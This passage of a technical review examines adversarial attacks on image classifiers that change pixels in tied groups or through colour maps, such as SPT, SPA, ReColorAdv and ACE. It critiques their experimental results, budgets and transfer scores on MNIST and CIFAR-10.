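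The effect of grouping also depends on how the model was trained. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares the loss gradients of ordinary models with those of robust models, including adversarially trained ones. The gradients of ordinary models look like noise, while those of robust models resemble the picture, concentrate on its edges and are much smaller. Grouping may therefore weaken an attack proportionally less against an adversarially trained model, although the smaller gradients weaken pixelwise and tied attacks alike. Much would depend on where the groups end. If the gradients have opposite signs on the two sides of an edge, they would cancel within a tile that crosses the edge but not within a superpixel that stops there.

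### Attacks with few free numbers

A tied attack is one kind of subspace attack, in which the attacker can only make changes by scaling and adding a limited number of patterns. The patterns in a tied attack are the group masks, so the subspace has one dimension per group. Several researchers have studied how much strength attacks lose when they are restricted to a subspace.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves that an attack's success under an L2 limit depends on the fraction of the gradient's length that remains after projection onto the subspace, which is the share calculated above. A random subspace with k of N dimensions keeps about √(k/N) of the length. For a random subspace with the 765 dimensions of SPA's table, out of 3,072, this is about half, and by the paper's bound the chance of keeping less than 40% is under one in a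 million. But the attacker gains nothing if the subspace is at right angles to the gradient. The guarantees cover two-class classifiers whose gradient is not too weak and doesn't change too quickly near the image.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested attacks restricted to random subspaces on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In one set of experiments, PGD could change only a random selection of pixel values. Under an L2 limit, success depended almost entirely on d · √(k/N), where k is the number of values free to change. Under an L-infinity limit, it depended on d · k/N.

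They derive both rules from a linear classifier. For this classifier, they also prove that the smallest budget that changes the label equals the distance between the score and the decision threshold, divided by the gain per unit of budget. The formula also applies to tied attacks. If the six-pixel picture's score is 30 away from the threshold, a pixelwise attack needs a budget of 3 and the tied attack needs 5.

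The L-infinity rule for random pixels does not carry over to tied attacks because tied pixels, unlike frozen ones, still move and use their share of the budget. An attacker who freezes three quarters of the pixels keeps a quarter of the gain. One who instead ties pixels in groups of four also has a quarter as many values to choose freely, but keeps half the gain if the pixels' gradients are independent.

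On an ImageNet network, Godfrey and colleagues found that attack success fell significantly only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the values. In the linear model, changing 10% of the values gives a tenth of the full gain, the same share that groups of 100 values with independent gradients would keep. Ilyas and colleagues ran a one-step attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of about 13 levels, setting a random 20% of the gradient signs correctly and the rest at random. The attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. Random signs cancel on average, so this attack had about a fifth of the full gain, as much as groups of 25 such values would keep. An attack that changes pixels in groups can therefore lose most of its strength and still succeed often against an undefended model, so a high success rate is weak evidence that grouping weakens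 the attack only a little.

An attack confined to a well-chosen subspace can need a much smaller perturbation than one confined to a random subspace. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet photographs to smooth waves spread across the image. This left 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions (1 in 64), the same number as one value per colour channel for each tile of 8 by 8 pixels. The attack still succeeded on every image. Its mean squared change was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack, so its L2 size was about 1.6 times as large. An attack in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions would need about 8 times the unrestricted attack's L2 size.

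The advantage has limits, as success fell to 95.5% with 588 dimensions and to 56% with 147. Guo and colleagues also cite a finding by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker that attacks confined to fine-grained changes don't bring the same benefits, so the small number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The smooth waves also match what the classifier responds to. They give neighbouring pixels similar changes, whereas tied perturbations make identical changes within each group, but the result suggests that the penalty for using compact groups could be much smaller than the 1/√n estimate implies.

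### A uniform change followed by small pixelwise ones

Laidlaw and Feizi prove that an attacker who combines tied and pixelwise changes can reach images that neither kind of change can reach alone. Their theorem concerns a greyscale image with at least two pixels and values from 0 to 1. The tied change multiplies every value by the same factor, between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂. The pixelwise change alters each value by up to ε₁, which is smaller than ε₂. At least one pixel must be brighter than ε₁/ε₂, because otherwise the scaling would keep every pixel within the pixelwise limit.

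An example with two pixels shows the idea of the proof. Let their values be 100 and 200 on the 0 to 255 scale, and suppose the attacker can brighten or darken the whole picture by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 8. The second pixel meets the brightness condition, which here requires a value above 80. Darkening both pixels by 10% gives 90 and 180, and adding 8 to the first gives 98 and 180.

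The pixelwise attack can't produce this result alone, because the second pixel has changed by 20. The uniform attack can't either, because the two pixels would need different factors, 0.98 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The general proof likewise darkens the image as far as the limit allows, brightens one pixel by ε₁, and shows by contradiction that neither attack alone can produce the result.

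The theorem establishes which images the attacker can reach, but not whether a classifier mislabels any of them. A pixelwise attack with a budget of 20 could also produce the pair 98 and 180. The combination therefore adds strength only if people accept a change of 20 levels when it is uniform but not when it varies independently from pixel to pixel. Experiments on perception would have to test this.

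For the additive groups that SPA uses, the linear model also gives the value of the combination. If a tied change with budget b comes first and a pixelwise change with budget a follows, the total gain is

b · Σ |g(G)| + a · Σ |gᵢ|.

Peng and colleagues tried such a combination on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 20 levels for SPA and then 2 for PGD. If each group has four independent gradients, PGD's 2 levels of pixelwise change have the same effect as 4 more levels of tied change. With 197 per group, they equal about 28 levels of tied change, more than SPA's whole budget.

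## Attack experiments that group pixels by intensity

Peng and colleagues ran two sets of experiments with groups based on intensity. For SPT, in 2018, they fitted one grey-level map to each classifier and put no limit on how much a pixel's value could change. For SPA, they computed a separate table of changes for each image and limited the size of every change. Both attacks beat PGD most clearly against networks trained on PGD images. But both also changed pixel values by more than PGD could, so the results don't separate the effect of grouping from the effect of larger changes.

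### SPT: one grey-level map per network

In these experiments, SPT's map combined eleven powers of the pixel value inside the sigmoid, with exponents from 0.04 to 25. On a scale from 0 to 1, exponents below 1 brighten a pixel and exponents above 1 darken it. For example, x^0.04 turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.97, and x^25 turns it almost black.

Peng and colleagues put the map in front of the frozen target network and trained the map's weights to raise the network's cross-entropy loss. Training needed only one pass through the 60,000 training images and took a few minutes. After that, the attacker no longer needs the network. But SPT can't adapt the recolouring to a particular picture, so the same recolouring has to harm the network's performance across the whole dataset.

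The team used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, shoes and bags. For each dataset, they trained five networks with different layouts, once normally and once with PGD adversarial training at a budget of 0.3 of the range. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage accuracy among the five networks under white-box attack. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method.

| Networks | No attack | FGSM | PGD | CW | SPT |
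|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.3–99.0 | 5.6–11.4 | 0–0.1 | 0 | 8.9–10.5 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 96.9–98.2 | 84.5–93.2 | 68.1–88.1 | 4–45 | 4.4–13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training | 89.8–91.4 | 4.4–9.6 | 0–0.1 | 0 | 9.2–10.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD training | 71.5–77.3 | 63.2–74.5 | 49.3–66.4 | 66–78 | 5.7–10.0 |

SPT was a weaker attack than PGD on ordinary networks, where PGD reduced accuracy to almost zero. SPT was the stronger attack on PGD-trained networks. The first PGD-trained MNIST network kept 88.14% accuracy under PGD but only 13.47% under SPT.

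The Carlini-Wagner attack, which is pixelwise, is a fairer comparison for SPT because neither attack has a fixed size limit. On the five PGD-trained MNIST networks, it reduced accuracy to 32, 5, 6, 4 and 45%, while SPT reduced it to 13.5, 5.1, 4.4, 9.0 and 7.3%. Carlini-Wagner therefore did slightly better than SPT on two networks and much worse on two others.

The CW figures should be read with some caution, however. They are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images. Also, when Peng and colleagues tested the five PGD-trained Fashion-MNIST networks on CW images built on another network, all five scored exactly 90%, well above the 71 to 77% they reached on unmodified images. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy that much, so something other than the attack must have differed between the two tests.

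In the transfer tests, the team learned the map on the first ordinary network and applied it to images for the other networks. On the other ordinary MNIST networks, SPT left 9 to 12% accuracy and PGD left 29 to 46%. On the PGD-trained MNIST networks, SPT left 5 to 9% and PGD left 90 to 95%. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD transferred better to the other ordinary networks, leaving at most 3% accuracy, while SPT left 10 to 13%.

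Oddly, the map learned on the first PGD-trained MNIST network reduced that network's accuracy to 13.47%, but the map learned on its normally trained counterpart reduced it to 5.23%. Two of the other four PGD-trained MNIST networks also did slightly worse against the borrowed map. A white-box attacker could have used the borrowed map too, so SPT's white-box figures are not the lowest accuracies that a map of this kind can produce. Peng and colleagues' claim that the weights converge quickly to the global optimum may be true of the loss, which the training maximises, but it isn't true of the number of errors.

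### What an accuracy of 10% means

Peng and colleagues counted the labels that the networks gave to SPT images and found that most networks gave almost every image the same label. When ten classes are about equally common, a classifier that does this is right about 10% of the time. The first MNIST network called every digit an 8, so its accuracy of 9.74% is the share of 8s in the test set. Another network called 99.93% of the digits 5, and another called 99.13% of them 2. The first Fashion-MNIST network labelled every image a bag and scored 10.00%. The one clear exception was a Fashion-MNIST network that divided its answers mainly among T-shirts, bags and shirts.

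Replacing every picture with a blank grey one would also produce a constant answer, because a network gives identical pictures identical labels. An accuracy near 10% could therefore come from an attack that makes the network classify a 7 as an 8, or from one that makes every digit unrecognisable to it. PGD, by contrast, reduces the accuracy of ordinary networks to nearly zero. To get almost every answer wrong, a network must give different labels to different pictures, so the attack has to respond to what each picture contains.

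The MNIST label counts match the accuracies of the ordinary networks but not those of the PGD-trained ones. Four of the PGD-trained MNIST networks scored between 4.4% and 9.0% under SPT, and the lowest score is less than half the accuracy a network would get by giving every image the same label. These networks must have used at least two labels and mostly given them to the wrong digits, so SPT did more than hide the digit from them.

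Peng and colleagues noticed that pictures with different shapes but similar brightness tended to get the same label. They speculate that on images unlike the training data, networks rely mainly on the distribution of pixel values and make little use of structure. This fits the counts, but it also suggests a less impressive explanation for SPT's success, since the networks were trained only on bright digits on a black background and the map removed that background.

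The formula supports this explanation. On MNIST, Peng and colleagues switched off the term meant to discourage drastic maps. Zero raised to any of the eleven exponents is still zero, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so a black pixel becomes mid-grey whatever the weights are. Most of a digit image is black. The printed formula therefore changes most of the image by half the range, when the PGD-trained networks had learned to resist changes of up to 0.3. A white pixel becomes the sigmoid of the sum of the weights. If the weights add up to 1, white becomes 0.73, and the contrast between stroke and background shrinks from 255 levels to about 59. (Peng and colleagues describe examples with backgrounds of differing brightness, so their program may have included a constant that the formula leaves out.)

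The term they kept for Fashion-MNIST doesn't work as a penalty either, at least as printed. It is 0.6 times the sum of the squared weights, but it is inside the sigmoid rather than in the loss, so it adds the same positive number to every pixel before the sigmoid. Large weights then push the whole picture towards white, which may be useful to an attacker.

One control would apply maps that nobody had optimised, such as a photographic negative, a plain grey background or a set of random weights. If accuracy fell to about 10% under these as well, learning the weights would have added little. SPT produced visibly different maps from different starting weights. Peng and colleagues present this as an advantage because a defender can't prepare for all of them, but it may equally mean that damaging maps are easy to find. A second control would stretch each attacked image back to the full intensity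 range before classifying it, which would undo much of the change whenever the strokes are still brighter than the background.

### The public MNIST challenge

Mądry and colleagues published adversarially trained MNIST networks and invited other researchers to attack them. The best white-box attack on the leaderboard had reduced accuracy to 88.79%, and the best black-box attack to 92.76%. Peng and colleagues report that SPT reduced accuracy to 9.79% and 9.80%.

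The leaderboard attacks obeyed a size limit and SPT did not, so the SPT paper calls the comparison "a bit unfair". "A bit" understates the difference, because the challenge measures how much damage an attacker can do within the limit, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that accuracy falls steeply soon after an attack exceeds it. Both of SPT's results are also about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. SPT does keep the changed digits legible to people, at least in the examples the team printed, while random changes of the same size might not. A leaderboard of accuracies can't measure this kind of naturalness.

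Almost any recolouring leaves a digit readable, because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. In early trials on colour pictures, however, Peng and colleagues found that high success rates came with images that were harder to make out and looked less authentic. They left this problem for later work. When they published SPA, they blamed the problem on SPT's lack of a limit on perturbation size and brought back such a limit.

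### SPA: a table for each image and a budget

SPA's experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST the targets were two versions of LeNet, an early design for reading digits. On CIFAR-10 they were WideResNet-32×10, a large network that Mądry and colleagues had used in their CIFAR-10 challenge, and the smaller ResNet-32. Peng and colleagues trained each network both in the ordinary way and with PGD images, and also built versions protected by randomised smoothing. The main settings were as follows, as fractions of the range for MNIST and in levels for CIFAR-10:

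| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the PGD attack | 0.3 | 8 |
| Budget of SPA | 0.4 | 20 |
| SPA followed by PGD | 0.4, then 0.1 | 20, then 2 |
| Budgets used in PGD training | 0.3 and 0.4 | 8, 20 and 22 |
| Standard deviation of the smoothing noise | 1.0 | 64 |

The experiments used 255 intensity bands on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 these split each channel into groups of a few values, but on MNIST the groups are very uneven. The black background, most of the picture, forms one group, and much of the stroke falls into a few bright bands. SPA can therefore only brighten the whole background by the same amount, which leaves it an even grey, while PGD leaves speckles. This may be why Peng and colleagues judged SPA's digits far more natural than PGD's despite SPA's larger budget.

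Smoothing makes a network's gradient unreliable because each noisy copy of an image gives a different gradient. For these networks, the attackers averaged the gradient over 50 noisy copies before each step. They also ran the CW attack for 1,000 iterations to make it stronger.

### White-box results

SPA was about as strong as PGD against ordinary and smoothed networks. Peng and colleagues found it superior against PGD-trained networks because, they say, it "allows a larger maximum perturbation size". They acknowledge that SPA alone does not beat PGD and CW in every case.

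The near tie on ordinary networks is weak evidence about grouping, because PGD with the usual budget already brings such networks close to zero accuracy, as in the SPT experiments. Even an attack with 2.5 times the budget can do almost no better. Accuracy can fall further on smoothed networks, and the tie there counts against SPA, since it needed a budget of 20 to match PGD with a budget of 8. The linear estimate for groups of four independent gradients predicts roughly this outcome.

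SPA followed by PGD was much stronger than PGD alone, and SPA followed by CW was the strongest attack on nearly every network. CW alone worked well against networks without randomness but poorly against smoothing. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor result to the randomness, which makes an accurate perturbation hard to compute. CW also minimizes the change needed to cause an error, so its images tend to end up just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can move them back. Starting CW from an SPA image probably puts the result further from the boundary.

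The combined attacks were again allowed larger changes. SPA and PGD together could change a CIFAR-10 pixel value by up to 22 levels, and CW added changes with no fixed size limit. To show that grouping pixels helps beyond allowing larger changes, one would have to replace the SPA change with a pixel-by-pixel change of the same size and see whether the combined attack became weaker.

### Transfer and the transfer score

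For the transfer tests, Peng and colleagues generated the images on a PGD-trained network (LeNet for MNIST, WideResNet for CIFAR-10) and tested them on the other networks. This puts PGD at a disadvantage, because the substitute network was trained to resist it. Peng and colleagues attribute PGD's weaker black-box results to its weak performance on the substitute. An attacker using PGD could have chosen a different substitute or raised the budget.

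SPA reduced accuracy on most targets, with or without defences. It was weakest against a PGD-trained LeNet on MNIST, where SPA with a budget of 0.4 was not significantly better than the other attacks. With a budget of 0.5, SPA reduced black-box accuracy to 54%.

A budget of 0.5 is just enough to turn any picture flat grey, a danger that Mądry and colleagues pointed out. SPA's 255 bands don't prevent this, because each intensity level has its own entry in the table. At a budget of 0.4, black and white still differ by at least 0.2. SPA evidently did not erase the digits at 0.5, since accuracy was 54% and blank pictures would have reduced it to about 10%. Peng and colleagues also say that people could still read the digits well. But this depended on the changes the search happened to produce, and neither the budget nor the grouping guaranteed it.

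The same arithmetic explains why accuracy on unmodified digits fell below 10% when they tried PGD training on MNIST with a budget beyond 0.5. They suggest that large unstructured changes destroyed the images' structure. But a tied attack with one band per intensity level could also turn every image into a single uniform shade, so training against it could fail in the same way.

To separate transfer from white-box strength, Peng and colleagues define a transfer score:

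transfer score = 1 / (mean of |accuracy on the substitute − accuracy on the target|),

where the mean runs over all the target networks. On CIFAR-10, SPA's score was 28.50% higher than PGD's and 386.75% higher than CW's. Because the score is a reciprocal, the differences in accuracy are less dramatic. A score 28.50% higher means an average gap 22% smaller. If PGD's average gap were 15 points, SPA's would be about 11.7 and CW's about 57.

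The score rewards consistency and ignores damage. An attack that changes nothing leaves similar networks with similar accuracies, so its gap is small and its score is high. The SPT experiments on MNIST contain all the numbers needed to show this. Peng and colleagues didn't use the score in that study, but it can be worked out from their transfer accuracies for the first ordinary network, as the substitute, and the nine other networks:

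| | Accuracy on the substitute | Mean accuracy on the nine targets | Mean gap in points | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.0% | 98.2% | 0.9 | 1.16 |
| SPT | 9.7% | 8.4% | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| PGD | 0.0% | 67.1% | 67.1 | 0.015 |
| CW | 0.0% | 89.1% | 89.1 | 0.011 |

Unmodified digits score more than twice as high as SPT. Blank pictures would score well too, because every network would be right about a tenth of the time. SPT left most of the targets with lower accuracy than the substitute, and because the formula uses absolute differences, the extra errors on those targets lowered its score.

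The comparison also puts strong white-box attacks at a disadvantage. PGD reduced the MNIST substitute's accuracy to zero, so every correct answer on a target counted against PGD. An attacker who can't see the target's weights cares about the target's accuracy, and ranking the attacks by that measure can change their order. On CIFAR-10, SPA followed by CW clearly outperformed all the other attacks. Since CW alone transferred poorly, most of this result must come from the SPA stage, which had a budget of 20.

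### Varying the budget and the number of bands

Peng and colleagues then varied SPA's budget and number of bands on CIFAR-10. In the white-box setting, accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew. Adding bands strengthened the attack at first, but made only a marginal difference beyond a certain number. In the black-box setting, a larger budget made the attack much stronger and extra bands had little effect.

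In the preprint, Peng and colleagues describe the transfer score as rising consistently with the budget and tending to fall as the number of bands grows, but in the published paper it levels off in both tests after a turning point. Both patterns could occur without any special property of tied changes. A large enough budget drives every network towards low accuracy, which narrows the gap between them. For example, the gap might shrink from 20 points, at accuracies of 30% and 50%, to 7 points, at 5% and 12%. More bands widen the gap if they let the attack fit the substitute more closely than the targets.

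From these tests, Peng and colleagues conclude that giving up some freedom to change pixels independently is worthwhile if it allows larger changes. The tests partly support this. Within SPA, at the settings they tried, increasing the perturbation budget strengthened the attack more than adding bands did.

These experiments don't show that making pixels change together is a benefit in itself. In the white-box test, finer groups never made the attack noticeably weaker, and a pixelwise attack is the finest possible grouping. If that trend holds down to single pixels, PGD with a budget of 20 would be at least as strong as SPA with the same budget. Grouping is worthwhile only if people accept a change of 20 levels when pixels change together and reject it when they change separately, which accuracy figures don't measure.

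Small images also limit what the band test can show. With 100 bands, the average group on CIFAR-10 already holds only about ten values, so increasing the number of bands to 255 changes little. The number of bands could matter far more in a large photograph.

### Adversarial training with SPA

If PGD training fails against SPA, a defender could train on SPA images. Peng and colleagues tried this with WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Running the full attack for every batch would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut from an earlier fast version of PGD training. The trainer updates the network's weights and SPA's table together, using gradients from a single backward pass. They used batches of 128 images, 80,000 iterations, a budget of 20 and a replay parameter of 4, the number of times the trainer reuses each batch.

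In white-box tests, the trained network resisted SPA and the other attacks barely better than a network with ordinary training. It showed considerable resistance to adversarial images made using another network, although SPA followed by CW still worked satisfactorily.

The white-box failure may only show that the training was weak, though Peng and colleagues take it as further evidence of SPA's strength. The test attack adjusts its table over 20 rounds, whereas each training batch gets four updates. If the step during training was also 2 levels and each table started from zero, four updates would reach at most 8 levels, well short of 20. The network would then have faced much milder attacks in training than in the test. Training with the full 20 rounds, even if slow, would show whether the failure comes from the defence itself or from using only four updates.

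There is also reason to expect training on SPA images to be easier than training on PGD images with the same budget. A network that resists all pixelwise changes of 20 levels must also resist SPA at 20, because those changes include the ones that shift grouped pixels together. A lasting failure against SPA would therefore mean that the network can't resist all pixelwise changes of this size.

### Grouping or the larger budget

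SPA had a budget of 20 levels and PGD had 8, so the larger budget could account for SPA's entire lead over PGD. Peng and colleagues included networks trained at 20 and 22 levels "for fair comparison", but the two attacks still had unequal budgets. PGD was tested against networks trained to resist changes more than twice as large as it could make, while SPA was tested against the same networks with a budget of 20.

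They justify the unequal budgets by saying that SPA's images at a budget of 20 look about as natural as PGD's at 8. This is a legitimate way to set up the comparison, but they support the claim with printed examples, not viewer ratings.

A few extra runs of the same attacks would separate the two explanations:

| Added attack | Budget | What a comparison with SPA at 20 would reveal |
|---|---|---|
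| PGD | 20 | What grouping costs or gains when size is equal |
| SPA | 8 | How much of SPA's strength comes from its extra 12 levels |
| Tied changes in random groups of the same sizes | 20 | Whether it matters that the groups follow intensity |
| PGD | The level at which viewers find it as natural as SPA | Whether grouping is worth its cost |

In the white-box setting, the first run's result is fairly predictable, because making grouped pixels change together can't strengthen the best attack at a fixed budget.

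Transfer is harder to predict. A pixelwise attack follows every detail of the substitute's gradient, including details that other networks don't share. Summing the gradient over a group removes some of these details and may remove less of what the networks have in common. SPA could therefore do worse than PGD at 20 levels on the substitute but better on other networks. That would be a benefit of grouping that the larger budget couldn't explain.

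The studies of neighbouring gradients don't establish whether pixels of equal intensity tend to have gradients of the same sign. Comparing SPA with an attack that groups values at random within the same channel would test this. If pixels of equal intensity do tend to share a gradient sign, SPA should be clearly stronger. If the two attacks were equally strong, only the look of the image could justify grouping by intensity.

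## Attack experiments that change colours through one map

On CIFAR-10, SPA used separate lookup tables for red, green and blue. The attacks in this section instead use a single function, called a colour map, to replace the whole colour of every pixel. Two pixels of the same colour still match afterwards, wherever they are in the picture. Most of these attacks also make similar colours change in similar ways, a safeguard that SPA lacks. Some of the experiments include controls missing from the tests of SPT and SPA, such as an unoptimised recolouring and a pixelwise attack with a larger budget.

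### Shifting hue and saturation

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) uses one of the simplest colour maps. It describes each pixel by its hue (a position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). The attack adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and does not change the value of any pixel.

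The attacker tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts on each image and stops at the first that fools the classifier. The hue shift can take any value from the first try, while the saturation shift starts at zero and its range widens with each try. The attacker needs only the classifier's predicted label, not its gradients.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of VGG16, an ordinary image classifier, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try, a random change of hue alone, fooled it on just over 14% of images. If that figure includes the 6.4% that VGG16 got wrong without any attack, the first try caused new errors on only about 8% of images, and most of the drop in accuracy came from later tries.

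The accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. This drop is expected because the network's training covered changes of only up to 8 levels, and a colour shift can be much larger. For example, moving a red of (200, 50, 50) a third of the way round the colour wheel gives a green of (50, 200, 50), which changes two of the colour values by 150. A VGG16 network trained on original and randomly shifted images kept an accuracy of 69.1%. The attacker has only two numbers to vary, so random training examples can cover most of what the attacker might do.

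Hosseini and Poovendran keep the value fixed to preserve the shapes of objects, but value is not the same as perceived brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 255, yet the blue looks much darker. A single colour map can also create false edges if it changes similar colours in different ways. The greys (101, 100, 100) and (100, 101, 100) look identical, but the first has a red hue and the second a green one. Adding 0.3 to the saturation turns them into roughly (101, 70, 70) and (70, 101, 70), so red and green specks could appear on a plain grey wall.

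### ReColorAdv and its grid of colours

Laidlaw and Feizi address this problem in their 2019 attack, ReColorAdv. They place a grid of points in a three-dimensional colour space and let the attacker choose a new colour for each point. A colour between grid points changes by a weighted average of the changes at the eight corners of its cell, with nearer corners counting more, so the map has no jumps. For example, halfway along an edge between corners that change by +4 and +2, the change is +3.

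The attack uses clipping to limit how far any colour may move along each axis of the colour space. It also adds a penalty to the attacker's loss that grows when neighbouring grid points move differently. The attack adjusts the grid for 300 steps of projected gradient descent and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

The main version works in CIELUV. Distances between colours in this space, as in the CIELAB space that SLIC uses, match how different the colours look more closely than distances in RGB do. CIELUV also separates brightness (L) from colour (U and V), so the attacker can limit changes to each separately. In one of Laidlaw and Feizi's examples, the RGB version leaves bright green blotches, while the CIELUV version looks more realistic.

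They set the limit in CIELUV at 0.06 of the range on each axis. They describe this as 6 units of L and 3 units of U and V, and say that people notice changes in brightness less than changes in colour. But their formula spreads 200 units of U over the range, which makes the limit on U 12 units. If the program followed the formula, the attack allowed larger changes in colour than in brightness, contrary to their stated aim.

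The grid has 16 points along the brightness axis and 32 along each of the other two. Laidlaw and Feizi found that a finer brightness grid sometimes gave light and dark shades of the same hue very different colours. For example, the light parts of a white car could turn green and the dark parts purple. The coarser grid makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out, because light and dark greys can still be several cells apart.

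Each grid point has three coordinates, so the attack sets 49,152 numbers, 16 times the 3,072 values that a pixelwise attack sets for a CIFAR-10 image. Colours two or more cells apart share no corners, so they can move independently. Interpolation doesn't preserve the order of brightness either. Neighbouring grid points are about 6.7 units of L apart, so their order reverses if the darker one rises by 6 and the brighter one falls by 6. Most of the constraint that makes similar colours change together must therefore come from the smoothness penalty.

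The penalty adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbours without squaring them. Along one row of grid points, changes of 0, 2, 4 and 6 get a penalty of 6, the same as changes of 0, 0, 0 and 6. The penalty therefore discourages variation but doesn't favour a gradual change over a sudden one. Squaring the differences would give the gradual change a penalty of 12 and the sudden one 36.

### ReColorAdv's results on CIFAR-10

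Laidlaw and Feizi tested ReColorAdv alone and together with a pixelwise attack that had a budget of 8 levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. TRADES is a training method designed to make models resist pixelwise changes.

| Training | No attack | Colour map in RGB | Colour map in CIELUV | Pixelwise | CIELUV map and pixelwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
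| On CIELUV colour maps | 88.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| On pixelwise attacks | 84.8 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| On both combined | 88.5 | 36.3 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 81.3 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 |

The colour map was slightly weaker than the pixelwise attack on the ordinary network, although it could change pixels much more. The RGB version had a limit of about 25 levels. The CIELUV limit has no fixed equivalent in levels, but Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, later ran ReColorAdv on larger photographs with almost the same limit and measured a largest change of 64 levels. If CIFAR-10 images changed by similar amounts, the largest change was about eight times the pixelwise limit. It would also be well above the RGB limit, which may explain why the CIELUV version did much more damage than the RGB version to the two networks trained only on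 pixelwise changes.

Letting the three channels interact made little difference in RGB. In another comparison, the full RGB map reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 8.2%, and separate maps for red, green and blue reduced it to 9.3%. If the separate maps kept 25 grid points per channel, they had 75 adjustable numbers, while the full map had 46,875. The gap was wider in CIELUV, where the full map reduced accuracy to 4.4% and separate maps reduced it to 8.4%. Colour maps can evidently break an undefended network with very few adjustable numbers, much as the subspace experiments suggested.

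The network trained on colour maps was only 5.7% accurate against pixelwise attacks. Surprisingly, it was also less accurate against colour maps than the network trained on pixelwise attacks. The network trained on both attacks combined did even worse against colour maps, with 19.5% accuracy.

Weak training attacks may be partly to blame. During training, the attacks ran for 100 steps instead of 300. When Laidlaw and Feizi also used 100 steps for testing, the network trained on both kept 21.4% accuracy under the pixelwise attack, but this fell to 7.5% with 300 steps. The network trained on pixelwise attacks alone barely changed, from 32.2% to 30.6%. The first network seems to have learned to resist unfinished attacks, a problem that may also have affected training on SPA images. (The TRADES network was a larger WideResNet, so its better results don't come from the training method alone.)

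The combined attack fooled the TRADES network on some images that neither pixelwise nor colour changes fooled it on alone, which the theorem on combined changes could not show. Out of every 1,000 test images, the network classified 844 correctly without an attack. Pixelwise changes fooled it on 308 of these and colour changes on 252. Even if these two groups did not overlap, neither attack alone would have fooled it on the other 284. Under the combined attack it classified only 220 correctly, so at least 64 images per 1,000 needed both kinds of change. But the combined attack also allows a larger total change, and Laidlaw and Feizi did not compare it with a pixelwise attack of that size.

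### Colour curves

Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE), the attack that Zhao and colleagues introduced, uses a simpler map that resembles the colour curves in photo-editing software. They divide each channel's range into K equal intensity bands and draw one straight segment in each. The segments join end to end, from black at 0 to white at 1. The attacker chooses how much each segment rises, written θ₁ to θ_K. None of these numbers may be negative, and they must add up to 1. A value x in band k becomes

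F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) · θₖ.

The first terms add the rises of all the earlier segments, and the last term adds the current segment's rise up to x. If every θ is 1/K, the map leaves colours unchanged.

Suppose there are four bands, with rises of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The values 0.24 and 0.26 lie on either side of the first boundary and become 0.096 and 0.116. They are still 0.02 apart, whereas SPA could have pushed them far apart or reversed their order because they are in different bands. Contrast still changes within the bands, falling by 60% in the first, where the curve is shallow, and rising by 60% in the second. A segment with no rise would give every level in its band the same value.

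ACE uses 64 bands per channel, so each band covers four levels. It has no fixed limit on pixel changes but adds a penalty when the map's rise across a band differs from 1/64. Without the penalty, the attack succeeded more often but the colours could become unrealistic.

ACE's curves are monotone, which appears to weaken the attack somewhat. *ALA* (2022) describes an attack that uses a similar filter to adjust only lightness. When a rule required lighter pixels to stay lighter, its success rate was about 10% below that of comparable white-box attacks. The paper attributes most of this gap to the rule and drops it, arguing that people are insensitive to lightness and have no original to compare with. That argument is hard to reconcile with Caselles and colleagues' warning that people may see different objects when contrast changes.

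*Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) describes a later version, AdvCF, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the parameters. In the usual setting, one segment of the curve can be at most 16 times as steep as another. This prevents bands from merging but still allows very large pixel changes. For example, if the curve is 16 times as steep over the top 20% of the range as over the rest, a light grey of 204 becomes a dark grey of about 51, a change of 153 levels. Zhao and colleagues argue that the limit needn't be tight because the filter keeps colours uniform even when it changes them a lot.

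They also tried recolouring images without optimisation, using two popular Instagram filters, which reduced a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. When they optimised colour curves to imitate the same two styles and fool the classifier, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%. The optimisation therefore accounts for most of the drop.

In tests of ACE, random search fooled the classifier less often than the gradient-based attack did. Adding bands made random search worse because it had more combinations to cover, but modestly improved the gradient-based attack. Reducing AdvCF from 64 bands to 8 lowered its success rate by 15% and its running time by a quarter.

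### Transfer at a larger pixelwise budget

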